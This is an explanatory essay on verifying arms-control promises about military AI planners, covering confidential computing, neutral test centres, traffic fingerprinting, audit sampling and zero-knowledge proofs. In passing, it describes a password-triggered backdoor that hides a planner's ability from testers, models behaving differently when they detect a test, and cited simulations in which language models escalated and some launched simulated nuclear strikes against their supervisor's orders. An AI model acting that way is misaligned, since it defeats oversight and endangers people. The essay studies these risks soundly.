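Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that run a program on data while hiding the data from the machine's operator. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to create a private key for signing messages. The chip encrypts everything a running program holds in memory. It also signs a fingerprint of the software on the machine, and the manufacturer's certificates let outsiders check that the signature came from a genuine chip.

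Before sending any data, each party compares this fingerprint with that of software it has already approved. Two millionaires could use such a machine to find out who is richer. Each would check the program and submit a bank balance. The machine would report only whose balance was larger, then delete both figures.

An AI test is harder to arrange because the owner's code for running the model may be secret too. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code. The machine then checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. The other side doesn't learn what the hidden code computes, but it can be fairly confident that the code isn't copying its secrets.

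### The neutral data centre

Harack and colleagues combine these tools in a scheme with two data centres, one in the inspected state and one on neutral ground. It would work as follows for Norland's strike planner.

1. Norland and Estmark inspect the hardware in both centres, then monitor it with cameras and other sensors that can detect tampering. They also control every connection to the outside.
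2. Norland runs its planner at home. As it does so, the hardware produces commitments to the weights, the code, the inputs and the outputs. Estmark receives the commitments but cannot read the data behind them.
3. Norland later sends the data, encrypted, to the neutral centre. Computers there check the data against the commitments.
4. Estmark sends in its test questions, also encrypted. Both governments have already approved the program that will run them.
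5. The program tests the planner. Both sides receive the agreed results, such as a pass or a fail, and the centre deletes Norland's data.

The commitments in the second step could come from confidential computing on the AI chips or from special network equipment that records the traffic between groups of chips. Recording traffic would also work with older chips, and the equipment might be simple enough for both sides to inspect or build together. But nobody has yet built such a system, and its cost and difficulty are uncertain. Using both methods would be safer. If an attempt to cheat had a 20 per cent chance of getting past one and a 5 per cent chance of getting past the other, it would have a 1 per cent chance of getting past both, provided they shared no weakness.

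A third country or an international body would run the neutral centre, and in normal operation nothing would enter or leave unless both rivals agreed. The host country could still seize the building, so Harack and colleagues suggest that each rival might keep the right to wipe or destroy the centre's memory without the other's consent. This would keep the weights secret in an emergency, but either rival could also use it to end a test that was going badly. Having several centres in different countries would make it harder for any one host to extract concessions by threatening to close its centre.

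Cutting the centre off from all networks would make theft harder, but the two governments would then struggle to monitor it remotely. The scheme can check only rules that software can test. It also works poorly for models that use outside tools such as the internet, because data can leak through those tools. An AI strike planner connected to live intelligence feeds might have the same problem.

Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme could cover a few important data centres in about a year, and that a broader system would take one to three years of intense work. They think construction of a neutral centre could start immediately, but acknowledge that some of its security problems have no publicly known robust solution. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls computing infrastructure trusted by both sides "a tall order".

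### Secret tests, and who checks them

Estmark would have to keep its questions secret, or Norland could train the planner to answer them acceptably. The questions may also be sensitive. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) gives the example of a test for knowledge of biological weapons, which may have to contain some of that knowledge. At a neutral centre, Estmark could ask about its real nuclear command sites without describing them to Norland.

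But Estmark could also use secret questions to spy. Harack and colleagues describe a test of whether a model recognises a particular camouflage pattern. The inspecting state would learn from the answer which camouflage could hide its vehicles, though the answer might have no bearing on compliance.

Limiting the results to yes or no reduces this leak but does not eliminate it. A thousand such answers carry at most 1,000 bits of information, while a two-terabyte model contains about 16 trillion, so Estmark could not copy the weights this way. But ten well-chosen questions can distinguish among 1,024 possibilities, so Estmark might be able to learn from ten answers which of a thousand airfields Norland planned to strike first.

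Norland can read the testing program beforehand and refuse to let it run, but this doesn't help much if the danger is in the hidden questions. Harack and colleagues suggest several partial remedies. Experts from neutral countries could read the questions. Norland could also have the centre replace some of them with public questions meant to test the same thing, then look for a suspicious change in the results. Or Estmark could commit to its questions before seeing how Norland planned to check them. If Estmark then refused a reasonable check, it would seem to be hiding something.

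Each of these checks must itself be verified, and Harack and colleagues don't claim to have solved that problem. The neutral experts are probably the most practical safeguard, although the scheme was meant to avoid relying on people. Unlike a computer, whose memory can be wiped, a person who has read the targeting data will remember some of it. For the hardest disputes, Harack and colleagues imagine assessors who send out only a yes or no on each question, perhaps by raising a flag that both sides can see from outside the building. In the extreme case, they would live and work in isolation for years afterwards. Harack and colleagues think this would be unworkable in most situations, but that a state might accept it to save an important agreement.

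Even an honest and well-protected test could miss a hidden ability. Norland might train its planner to refuse to plan any attack on Estmark's command unless the request contained a password, which Estmark's testers would be unlikely to guess. Finding the trick might require examining the training code and data, which Norland would guard at least as closely as the weights.

### What the pilots tested

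In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran a small test with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that Anthropic's staff supplied GPT-2, an old public model, in place of the company's secret ones. The institute's staff supplied five rows from the biology dataset CAMEL-bio in place of its confidential tests.

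Each side also provided a mock version of its material, so that a researcher could write the test without seeing the originals. Both sides approved the code, and the test ran on a protected machine in Microsoft's cloud. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, but transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. They were all on the same call and had no real secrets to protect, so rival governments would presumably take far longer.

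According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, both assets in the pilot were public. Harack therefore overstates the pilot in describing it as using private data from several organisations. It showed that two organisations could agree on a joint test and run it on this kind of hardware, but not that either would trust the hardware with something valuable.

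A later test did involve real secrets. Isaac, Messing and Lum (August 2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside evaluators had tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions. AVERI, an independent research institute, used questions that no model had processed before, on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute separately tested the model with its own private questions about harmful content.

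AVERI still had to trust Google in two important ways. Rewriting the model to run only on open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI could not inspect all the code. Google also supplied the cloud and the service that checked the chip's signed report. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement, as a friendly evaluator reasonably might, but Estmark would be unwise to accept the same terms from Norland.

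Both tests were also small. The largest models run on many chips, and the 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal secrets about a model. NIST, the American standards agency, is working with OpenMined on further evaluations, which should inform voluntary standards.

### Could the hardware resist a major power?

Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models but may not protect state secrets, because companies designed it for business use rather than to withstand a great power. If the United States or China tried hard to break it, he writes, "it might be foolhardy to bet against them". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a similar warning about existing chips.

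An attacker with access to the building could, for example, measure how much electricity a chip uses. Harack and colleagues note that readings taken 1,000 times a second can reveal data from a running model even when confidential computing is on. Joint guards and cameras at a neutral centre would make such measurements harder to take, which is a good reason not to run the tests on either side's premises.

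A neutral location doesn't remove the need to trust the chip's manufacturer. Trask and colleagues explain that the protection holds as long as the cloud company and the manufacturer don't conspire against the user. Most businesses can safely assume they won't. But the chips in both pilots came from American companies, and the Chinese military would have to assume that the US government could pressure those companies. The Pentagon would presumably have the same concern about chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

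Buying the chips and examining them is only a partial answer, because nobody can verify the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues therefore prefer to put some of the checks in simpler equipment outside the chip. They also want much more research on whether confidential computing can withstand very sophisticated attacks. Until that research exists, a state would take a serious risk by sending its best military model to a neutral centre.

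### Is the tested model the one in service?

A matching commitment doesn't show that Norland's headquarters uses the file it sent for testing.

One option is to run the same code and weights on protected hardware both during the test and in service, and compare the signed fingerprints. Harack and colleagues also propose a timed challenge, in which Estmark would send a random problem that a chip could solve quickly only if it already had the declared model in memory. The chip might have 50 milliseconds to reply, while swapping models would take seconds or longer. Estmark could challenge all the declared chips at once, so that one could not answer for another, and the neutral centre could later check the replies against its own copy of the model.

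Nobody has yet designed a suitable problem. The challenge would not cover chips that Norland had never declared, and it would show only which model was in memory at that moment, so Estmark would have to repeat it often.

Britain's experience with Huawei shows how hard it can be to confirm that the product examined is the same as the one in use. Huawei was supplying equipment for British telephone networks, so in 2010 the company and the British government set up an evaluation centre in Oxfordshire. Huawei paid for the centre, where security-cleared staff could read the company's source code. Harack and colleagues cite Huawei and Microsoft as precedents for letting governments examine sensitive code in a tightly controlled place.

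The staff found serious faults in Huawei's software, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre attributed to poor engineering rather than Chinese state interference. But telephone equipment runs a program that the manufacturer builds from the source code, and the surest way to show that the two correspond is to build the program again and get an identical copy. In 2019 the evaluation centre's oversight board reported that flaws in Huawei's build process still prevented this on a large scale. Although the staff had had access for more than eight years, the board could not be confident that the code they had read was the code used to build the programs running in British networks.

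The access also did not protect Huawei's place in the market. In 2020 the British government ordered telephone companies to remove its equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. American sanctions had disrupted Huawei's supply of chips, and British officials no longer thought they could manage the security risk of its future products.

An AI model is easier to match in one respect, because its weights are already in the form the computer uses and a commitment can identify them exactly. The software that runs the weights raises the same difficulty as Huawei's software. Even in the Google test, outsiders could not independently rebuild an identical copy of the protected machine's operating system, because each build included a private signing key. Norland could also change the planner's behaviour by editing its standing instructions, so a commitment would have to cover those as well.

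Huawei had a commercial reason to cooperate because Britain could stop buying its equipment. Estmark would not be Norland's customer, so it would have less leverage when a build failed to match. The centre's staff could also study equipment of the kind the networks used, but Estmark's auditors could not expect to take a computer from Norland's headquarters.

The problem is worse for models inside drones and missiles, which spend little time connected to a data centre. Harack and colleagues suggest loading an approved model onto each weapon, encrypting it with a key unique to that device, and recording a fingerprint. Inspectors could later check the weapon, or perhaps its wreckage, for the same model. Harack and colleagues know of no hardware that can do this, and think it might take several years to develop.

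## Auditing a model inside the state's own data centre

A neutral test site requires Norland to send the weights of its best military model abroad, where one equipment failure could give Estmark a permanent copy. Other designs keep the weights at home and bring the checking equipment to them. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes one such design in detail, which two rival states could fit to their existing data centres. It is nicknamed Glass Perimeter because the boundary between the two sides' equipment is mostly glass fibre.

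Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which produced the draft superintelligence treaty, and published the paper as a working draft so specialists could point out its mistakes.

### Fingerprints at the door

As with warhead detectors, neither side can be sure that the other's electronics do only what they should. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip without adding any circuitry, in a way that even an electron microscope would probably not reveal. Cankaya therefore has each side rely on its own computers instead of a chip that both trust, and uses simple optical parts that both can inspect to control what passes between them. The main part is a splitter, which has no electronics where anyone could hide anything. In its simplest form, it is two glass fibres fused together so that light entering one leaves through both.

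Suppose Norland's officers send requests to the strike planner and receive its answers over a fibre cable. A device that Estmark trusts sits on that cable, inside Norland's data centre. It reads all the traffic but sends out only cryptographic commitments, one fingerprint for each slice of it.

A splitter on the outgoing fibre gives Norland a copy of everything the device sends. Norland calculates the same fingerprints from its own records and confirms that the device is sending nothing else. Its equipment also re-sends the signal with fresh timing, in case the device has hidden a message in the light itself. Another splitter lets Estmark check that Norland passed the fingerprints on unchanged.

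The number of fingerprints would probably show how busy the planner was, and a burst of planning can be a sign of war. Norland might have to send filler traffic to hide such bursts. It would also have to keep the original traffic, or be able to reproduce it exactly, for as long as the treaty required, because it would fail the audit if it couldn't produce a record matching a fingerprint. An archive of every request to a strike planner would be a prime target for spies.

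### The sealed room

When Estmark challenges a fingerprint, Norland takes the matching request, the answer and the weights into a sealed room in the same data centre. Norland, Estmark and a third party have each supplied a computer for the room, and the three computers use different hardware and software. Each computer receives the same data, checks the records against the fingerprint, reruns the model on the request and compares the result with the recorded answer. A program that both governments have approved then checks whether the request or the answer broke the rules.

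The room releases a signed verdict only if the computers agree, and both governments see the verdict as it leaves. If the audit finds no problems, the verdict need only list the fingerprints examined. The room might hold as few as three racks of equipment, which would make it easier to guard than a whole data centre. It needs to be well guarded because Estmark's computer would be handling Norland's weights and orders, and a leak of even a few bits could matter.

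Rerunning the model takes powerful AI chips, which a state may not fully trust even if it bought them itself. Cankaya would pair each fast machine with a very simple one that holds the recorded answer. The fast machine receives only the request, so it has to do the calculation and can't fake a match.

The calculation must also give exactly the same result. AI chips round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result. That order depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests the chip processes together, and Norland would have to log these details. Cankaya has reproduced a public model with four billion parameters in this way, using software that was not built for speed.

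If the results don't match, Norland may have cheated, or a machine may have failed. Cankaya leaves the investigation largely to the negotiators, but warns that a treaty would soon collapse if the inspecting state treated every fault as a violation. The paper cites the mistaken certainty about Iraq's weapons as an example of where ambiguous technical evidence can lead. The two sides would also need to cap the number of faults, since Estmark could rig its computer to fail as a way of leaking information from inside the data centre.

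The room protects Norland's secrets better than Estmark's. Anything either side enters goes to all the computers. If Estmark wanted to compare Norland's plans with a list of its own real nuclear command sites, it would have to put that list on a Norland computer in a building Norland owns. With a neutral data centre, Estmark could at least encrypt its questions and send them to a site Norland didn't control.

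### What a clean audit proves

Estmark could not recompute everything a large data centre produces, so Cankaya relies on random samples, as New START did with missiles. Let p be the share of outputs that break the rules, and suppose that Estmark checks n outputs at random and always recognises a violation. The chance that it finds nothing is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Estmark can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any value of p that would make a clean result less than 5 per cent likely. The largest share it can't rule out is therefore the one for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

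p ≈ 3/n

If 300 random checks find no violations, the share of outputs that break the rules is probably below 1 per cent. With 3,000 checks the limit is 0.1 per cent, and with 10,000 it is 0.03 per cent. The total number of outputs hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so a huge data centre needs about as many checks as a modest one.

Spot checks work well for a promise about routine behaviour. If Norland promised to use only a declared model but secretly sent one request in a hundred to another, 300 checks would have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. But a single plan to attack Estmark's nuclear command could start a war. If the planner produces a million outputs and Estmark checks 10,000 of them, its chances of catching such a plan are as follows:

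| Forbidden orders among a million outputs | Chance that 10,000 random checks find at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

A clean audit of 10,000 outputs could therefore miss nearly 300 forbidden orders. If there were only one, Estmark would have to check 950,000 outputs to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

Cankaya answers that a state that wants to keep its cheating secret must never be caught, so even a modest risk of detection may deter it. That is reasonable for a state that cheats day after day. But if it gives only a single order, with a 1 per cent chance of detection, the penalty would have to be 99 times the gain for cheating to stop being worthwhile. A government about to start a war would probably not care much about being caught breaking a treaty, and the audit might not happen until after the attack.

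Estmark could improve its odds by checking everything from the days of a crisis, or by running the screening program on every output. A strike planner might produce few enough outputs for all of them to be checked. But Norland would then pass its entire operational record through a room containing Estmark's computer, and one leak could expose far more than a leak from a small sample would.

### What is still missing

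*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes the device on the cable in more detail. Besides taking fingerprints, the device would overwrite the parts of the traffic where a message could be hidden without affecting the content. Some of those parts need random values, and a side that controlled the random numbers could misuse them. Each side would therefore commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the device would combine the two.

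So far this device exists only as a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100,000 megabits a second. Other engineers have built equipment that cleans traffic at full speed, but only for an owner who trusts it. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with the parts adding little. They had public chatbots in mind, and a strike planner on an isolated network would probably need much less speed.

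They also expect some leakage to remain, mostly in the model's own answers, until replay can reproduce those answers exactly. They think preventing all leakage is futile, so they want to keep the leaks too small to carry most useful results out of the building. This is less reassuring for a strike planner, because an order to attack can be short enough to fit in a small leak.

The device records fingerprints only of requests that cross its cable, so officers would have to work outside the monitored area. Guards, cameras and sensors would have to ensure that the machines had no other connection to the outside. Cankaya and colleagues leave that problem to others. A military might find it the hardest part to accept, since Estmark would have monitoring equipment permanently installed in one of its buildings.

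The design also does not address a second model elsewhere. In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a discussion of the draft on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that a government could build data centres its rival didn't know about, so the two sides would at least need a trusted way to track chips. The respondent conceded that this was a very important problem but considered it outside the proposal's scope, because its solutions seemed more political than technical.

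### Meters, interviews and other layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats network taps as one of six "layers" of verification. Each layer is a largely independent way to check whether a state is complying, so a state that evaded one might still be caught by another.

| Layer | What the inspecting state learns | What the two sides must trust | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | What the chips ran, through a confidential analysis | The chips' designers and makers | Thoroughly vetted designs, and chips that use them |
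| Network taps | Whether the data passing between chips fits the declared work | Taps that both sides have vetted, and a secure cluster for the analysis | Suitable taps, analysis software and the cluster |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters | Whether declared work accounts for the computing done | The sensors, and a secure cluster to rerun some of the work | Sensors, tamper-proof casings and good estimates of normal power use |
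| Whistleblower programmes | What insiders choose to report | No special equipment, but insiders must trust the protection on offer | Evidence of how well they would work |
| Staff interviews | Whether employees' accounts are consistent | No special equipment, unless the interviewers use lie detectors | Evidence of how well they would work |
| National intelligence | Whatever its agencies can find | Its own agencies | Evidence that third parties can check |

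The paper covers AI work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. The rules it considers include limits on military models, but it notes that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. A strike-planning system that runs on a few servers could fall outside most of these layers.

Power meters, for example, would reveal very little about Norland's secrets, and almost nothing about what its planner recommends. Inspectors would use the power readings to estimate how much computing a data centre had done, then check that total against the declared work. At a site with 10,000 chips, an estimate accurate to 1 per cent would still leave the work of 100 chips unexplained. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates power monitoring as usable now for detecting large-scale computing, but finds no published study of how often it mistakes other heavy computing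 for AI training.

An inspector could interview officers about whether they read each plan before approving it, which no meter or fingerprint can show. But a small military project needs only a few loyal people, who might all lie. For this reason, according to the paper, methods that rely on staff probably wouldn't work for small-scale AI. The paper also says that better lie detectors might help but would be open to abuse. Interviews would also let a rival's inspectors question people who know Norland's target list, which few armed forces would accept.

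Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, states could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress.

### Secure hardware in military data centres

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose locking a small extra processor in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip. The processor would record what the chip did and produce statements about it that outsiders could verify. They suggest installing such hardware in government and military data centres with no connection to the outside. Only a minimal statement of compliance would leave the data centre, for example that the chips had run one declared model and nothing else.

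Estmark would learn less from this than from an inspector's visit, but both sides would have to trust the extra processor and the enclosure. They could design them together. If the rivals can't cooperate on that, each could supply its own processor, and the chip would lock if the processors' results differed. They would still need an enclosure that both trusted, or perhaps two nested enclosures, one made by each side.

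International staff would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. At that rate, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 sabotaged devices, but only a 0.1 per cent chance of detecting a single one. One compromised device might be enough to copy a model out of the protected system, so random checks have the same weakness here as with forbidden orders.

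The hardware might be useful even without an arms control treaty. If a model tried to cheat on its safety tests, Norland could use the records to prove the incident to other states, which might otherwise suspect a trick to make them slow down. Reports sent through the incident channel between Washington and Beijing come without such evidence.

Aarne and Petrie are much less sure about controlling what weapons do. They ask how a state could turn an arms control promise into a rule that a processor can check, and how to stop an army from swapping in an unrestricted chip when war begins. They also note that a chip would have trouble detecting whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone carried packages or bombs. A rule that Norland may run only a certain model is easier to check than a rule against attacking nuclear command, which requires the processor to have information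 about what is at a set of coordinates.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists this kind of hardware among the mechanisms that still need research, and finds that the hardware a treaty would need most is generally the least mature. It cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that it would take about four more years for enough chips to have them. By the time such chips were common, Norland might have replaced its strike planner several times.

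### A proof instead of a room

The two sides could replace the sealed room with a zero-knowledge proof that the declared model had produced a recorded answer. None of Estmark's equipment would then touch the weights or the orders. Estmark would have to trust the mathematics and its own software, but not Norland's computers. The two sides would still need the device on the cable, because the proof is of little use unless the record matches the real traffic.

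These proofs take a lot of computation. Cankaya cites a research system called zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one graphics processor to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, covering 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words). At that rate, one processor could produce about 108 proofs a day. In a data centre with 200,000 processors, 100 of them (0.05 per cent) could produce around 11,000 a day. If every proof succeeded, Estmark could rule out a violating share above 0.028 per cent. Cankaya estimates that a model 100 times larger would need ten times the processor time per proof, assuming that a trend seen in much smaller models continues.

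Judging by the same figures, Norland could prove every output instead of a sample. A million proofs at 803 seconds each would keep about 25 processors busy for a year, or about 250 for the larger model. Longer plans would need more processors, but a major military could probably afford them. Proving every output would deal with the rare forbidden order better than sampling, and without passing Norland's records through Estmark's computer.

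Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, is more pessimistic, estimating that such proofs are roughly 5 to 10 years from use. No major AI company offers them, and their cost for the most advanced models is far above what is commercially practical. The disagreement is partly about the task. A commercial service would have to attach a proof to each of millions of answers without keeping customers waiting, while an auditor can wait. But Ansari also finds that none of the 20 mechanisms in the study is adequate against a highly capable state running its own model. These ratings are weaker evidence about equipment built for a treaty, because they are based mainly on commercial products, which weren't designed for rival governments.

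Some of the mathematics is also unfinished. Most of these systems hide the weights but reveal the model's structure, such as its number of layers, which Norland might want to keep secret. They also use whole numbers, so they don't exactly reproduce the rounding on an AI chip. Cankaya calls including that rounding in a proof an open and intricate problem.

Even a perfect proof of the calculation would show only which model had answered, and someone would still have to decide whether the answer was forbidden. If a program can apply the rule, such as by searching a plan for listed coordinates, Norland can include that program in the proof. But a plan might threaten Estmark's nuclear command without naming it, for example by cutting the power to a whole district, and a person may have to judge such a plan.

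*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no general method can keep the data secret when the check depends on outside judgement. The proof uses an idealised judge whose answers are random, so it doesn't rule out a method for some particular kind of judgement. The paper also shows that the problem can be avoided if the judge cryptographically signs each answer. Norland could then prove to Estmark that a genuine judge had cleared the plan, without revealing the plan itself. The judge would still have to read it, and both governments would have to trust the judge to answer honestly.

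## Which arms control compromises carry over to military AI

Nuclear arms control offers four main compromises between verifying compliance and protecting military secrets. Inspectors can watch a factory's gate without going in, as the Americans did at Votkinsk, or count warheads under covers, as both sides did under New START. They can also use an instrument that gives only a yes-or-no result, which scientists have built but no treaty has adopted. Finally, governments can leave the activity that is hardest to verify out of the treaty, as they did with underground nuclear tests in 1963.

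Norland and Estmark could try an AI version of each arms control compromise to check their promise that neither side's strike planner will propose an attack on the other's nuclear command.

| Compromise | AI equivalent | What it would confirm | What it would leak | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the gate | Accounting for AI chips, or fingerprinting a data centre's traffic | How much computing is declared, and that records match the traffic | Where the chips are and how busy they are | A planner needs few chips, and a model can leave by cable |
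| Counting under a cover | Counting chips, models or officers' approvals while the content stays hidden | The numbers a state has declared | The size and pace of military planning | The hidden content may break the rule |
| A yes-or-no measurement | A secret test of a secret model that releases only the verdict | That one model passed one test | Very little per verdict | The model may behave differently in a real crisis |
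| Leaving out the hardest item | A limit on large training runs that ignores strike planners | Compliance with the narrower rule | The least of the four | The dangerous use stays legal |

Paul Nitze, the American arms negotiator, set a useful standard for judging these compromises, quoted in *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021). He considered verification good enough if it caught any militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side the benefit. By that standard, inspectors could miss a few warheads among thousands. But a single plan to attack Estmark's nuclear command could be militarily significant, and Estmark might have only minutes to respond.

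### Watching the gate

Inspectors can monitor missiles leaving a factory by watching the gate, because a missile is too big to leave any other way. A model can leave through any cable, and a typical data-centre link could transfer a two-terabyte model in under three minutes. A system that fingerprints the traffic would therefore have to cover every cable.

Chips are more like missiles, because they are physical objects that a state can't copy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using cameras to check that nobody moves or tampers with them. It also suggests comparing buildings with the designs states declared, as IAEA inspectors do, and using suppliers' documents to look for hidden data centres. Harack and colleagues add that a country's stock of chips is finite, so every chip it accounts for leaves fewer for forbidden work, unless it is making chips in secret.

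Accounting for a state's AI chips is a better check on large training runs than on strike planning. If a state owned a million chips and could account for 99.9 per cent of them, the other 1,000 would be far too few to train a leading model quickly. They could still be enough to run a finished strike planner, which might need only a few dozen.

Armed forces would also object to telling a rival where their chips are, since that would give it a list of targets. Harack and colleagues suggest research into data centres built in containers, which both sides would inspect and fit with monitoring equipment before the owner moved them to secret locations. The rival would then receive data from the equipment without knowing where it was, so it would find it hard to send anyone to check that the equipment still worked.

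### Counting under a cover

Inspectors under New START could ignore dummy warheads because each one counted against the host's own limit. Norland, by contrast, would gain by passing off a harmless model as its strike planner, so Estmark would learn very little from counting models under a cover.

The two countries could restore the New START incentive by limiting the number of chips in their military planning centres. Estmark could count closed cabinets without knowing what ran on them, and Norland would gain nothing by declaring an empty one. The limit might slow planning in a crisis, but it would not affect what the planner recommends.

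Counting works better for a promise that a human will approve every plan. Norland could commit cryptographically to a record of each plan. Estmark would then choose some records at random and see only the time and the approving officer's digital signature. As with the written statement at a Russian missile base, Norland would have to fix its answers before it knew which ones Estmark would check. The records would show that an officer had approved each plan, but not that the officer had read it.

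Even the number of records could be revealing. Daley warns that a series of such totals can reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and that records of when chips fail can show how reliable a country's computing is. Harack and colleagues note that a state can hide the number of commitments by combining them into one short string. But Estmark needs to know the total to choose a fair sample, so Norland would probably have to add blank records to reach the same total every day.

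### A yes-or-no measurement

A yes-or-no test suits AI better than warheads in one respect. Inspectors could make only a few dozen measurements of each warhead, while a secure computing site could run a model through hundreds of thousands of scenarios. If Norland's planner proposed a forbidden attack once in 100,000 scenarios, testing it on about 300,000 random scenarios would give Estmark a 95 per cent chance of detecting at least one such proposal. The site could release a single verdict for the whole batch, which would reveal almost nothing else.

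The two sides would still have to decide how many bad answers to tolerate. If a single bad answer meant failure, a model that gave one only once in a million scenarios would fail this test about a quarter of the time. A military that wanted to keep the promise might not accept that risk.

The bigger difficulty is that passing a test would prove less about a model than about plutonium. Plutonium emits the same neutrons whether or not an inspector is present, but a model may behave differently when it detects a test. The Trilateral Initiative could also define weapons plutonium by the ratio of two isotopes. Nobody has found a similar property inside a model that shows it will never recommend a particular attack, so Estmark would have to rely on the test scenarios it had thought to include.

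*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that confidential computing currently suits small tasks on a single chip better than whole training runs, which need many chips working together. Running a two-terabyte planner would also need many chips.

### Leaving the hardest item out

An AI treaty on the 1963 model might limit training runs in large data centres, which are easier to check, and leave military applications alone. One argument for this approach, from Harack and colleagues, is that agreements on the sources of power tend to last longer than agreements on its uses. After the Second World War, for example, it was more practical to control coal and steel than tanks. They also think it is too early to know how AI will change warfare, so rules about particular uses may soon be out of date.

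But the promise about strike planners is the hardest item here. Norland could comply with a limit on training and still adapt a permitted model to plan an attack on Estmark's command. The 1963 treaty had the same weakness, since both superpowers complied with it by moving their tests underground.

The governments could instead make the promise without verifying compliance, as states did with biological weapons in 1972. According to Harack and colleagues, the great powers accepted that unverified ban partly because they thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten their security seriously. Estmark could hardly think the same about an attack on its nuclear command.

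A partial treaty might still be a useful start. Baker recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with legal powers and precedents that would let governments close the gaps quickly once they had the political will. With this preparation and secure ways to check chips without exposing secrets, he expects the foreseeable problems to be no worse than those that nuclear arms control managed. His case mainly concerns AI development on thousands of specialised chips, so it supports limits on training much more than checks on a small AI system that plans strikes. The gaps may also stay open for a long time, since governments did not finish negotiating a treaty against underground nuclear tests until 1996.

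### The missing neutrons

Inspectors could distinguish a banned SS-20 missile from a permitted SS-25 by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent measurement that would reveal a harmful outcome before it happened.

Computers give off physical signals, including heat, sound and radio waves. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) explains that measuring them is attractive because the readings reach the inspecting state without passing through any chip or software that the operator controls. These signals are known to reveal something about a computer's work when nobody is trying to hide it, but how far they can limit an operator who is trying to hide it remains an open question. Even a perfect power reading would show how heavily Norland was using its chips but not what its AI system recommended.

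Fujimoto and Benz are therefore right about behaviour, but their comparison with neutrons slightly understates how well AI models can be identified. The neutron reading showed which type of missile was in the canister, and the treaty had already banned the SS-20, so the reading didn't have to show that the missile was dangerous. A cryptographic fingerprint identifies a model far more precisely than a neutron reading identified a missile, so if a treaty listed permitted models, inspectors could check very reliably whether a model was on the list. The two governments would still have to agree on which models to permit, and to do so again whenever either side updated its planner, which can happen in a day, whereas a new missile type takes years to develop.

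Fujimoto and Benz also raise a problem that missiles never posed, which is that an AI system may itself choose to escalate. They cite 2024 simulations by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played military or foreign policy leaders. All five showed some escalation, occasionally sudden, and most chose violent or nuclear actions on rare occasions. Xu and colleagues studied 12 newer models in 2025, and some launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

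These were simulations with models that are now old, and a planner that only advises officers cannot launch anything. Still, the simulations suggest that Norland might not know whether its own promise was true. Arms control usually assumes that a government knows how many missiles it has and that the hard part is convincing its rival. With AI, an honest government could give a false assurance. Norland therefore has its own reason to want good tests, although it could run them without showing Estmark the results.

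Fujimoto and Benz suggest, as a partial remedy, limiting the computing power used for military AI, which is easier to measure than behaviour. They suspect that military systems that use more computing power tend to be riskier, but want others to test this hypothesis. Daley points out that better algorithms let developers do more with the same computing power, so a fixed limit would gradually become less useful.

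### When military and civilian AI look alike

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in their 2023 article *Dual Use Deception* that a technology is hardest to control when its military and civilian uses look alike to outsiders and are closely integrated in the same places. Daley describes how they contrast missile silos, which are large, fixed and unlike anything else, with biotechnology fermenters, which have many civilian uses.

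Norland's strike planner may be a commercial model that its army has adapted, running on the same chips as an office assistant. Its targeting data and standing instructions are plainly military, but Norland wants to hide those most. Estmark could therefore distinguish the planner from a civilian model only by seeing its most sensitive contents.

Governments can change how closely their AI systems are integrated with other sensitive equipment. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI data centres away from such equipment, so that a later inspection would expose less. Norland could run its planner in a separate building with no weapons research or intelligence files nearby. This is one of the cheaper preparations, and Norland could make it before any treaty existed. But a separate building would be easier for an enemy to identify and attack.

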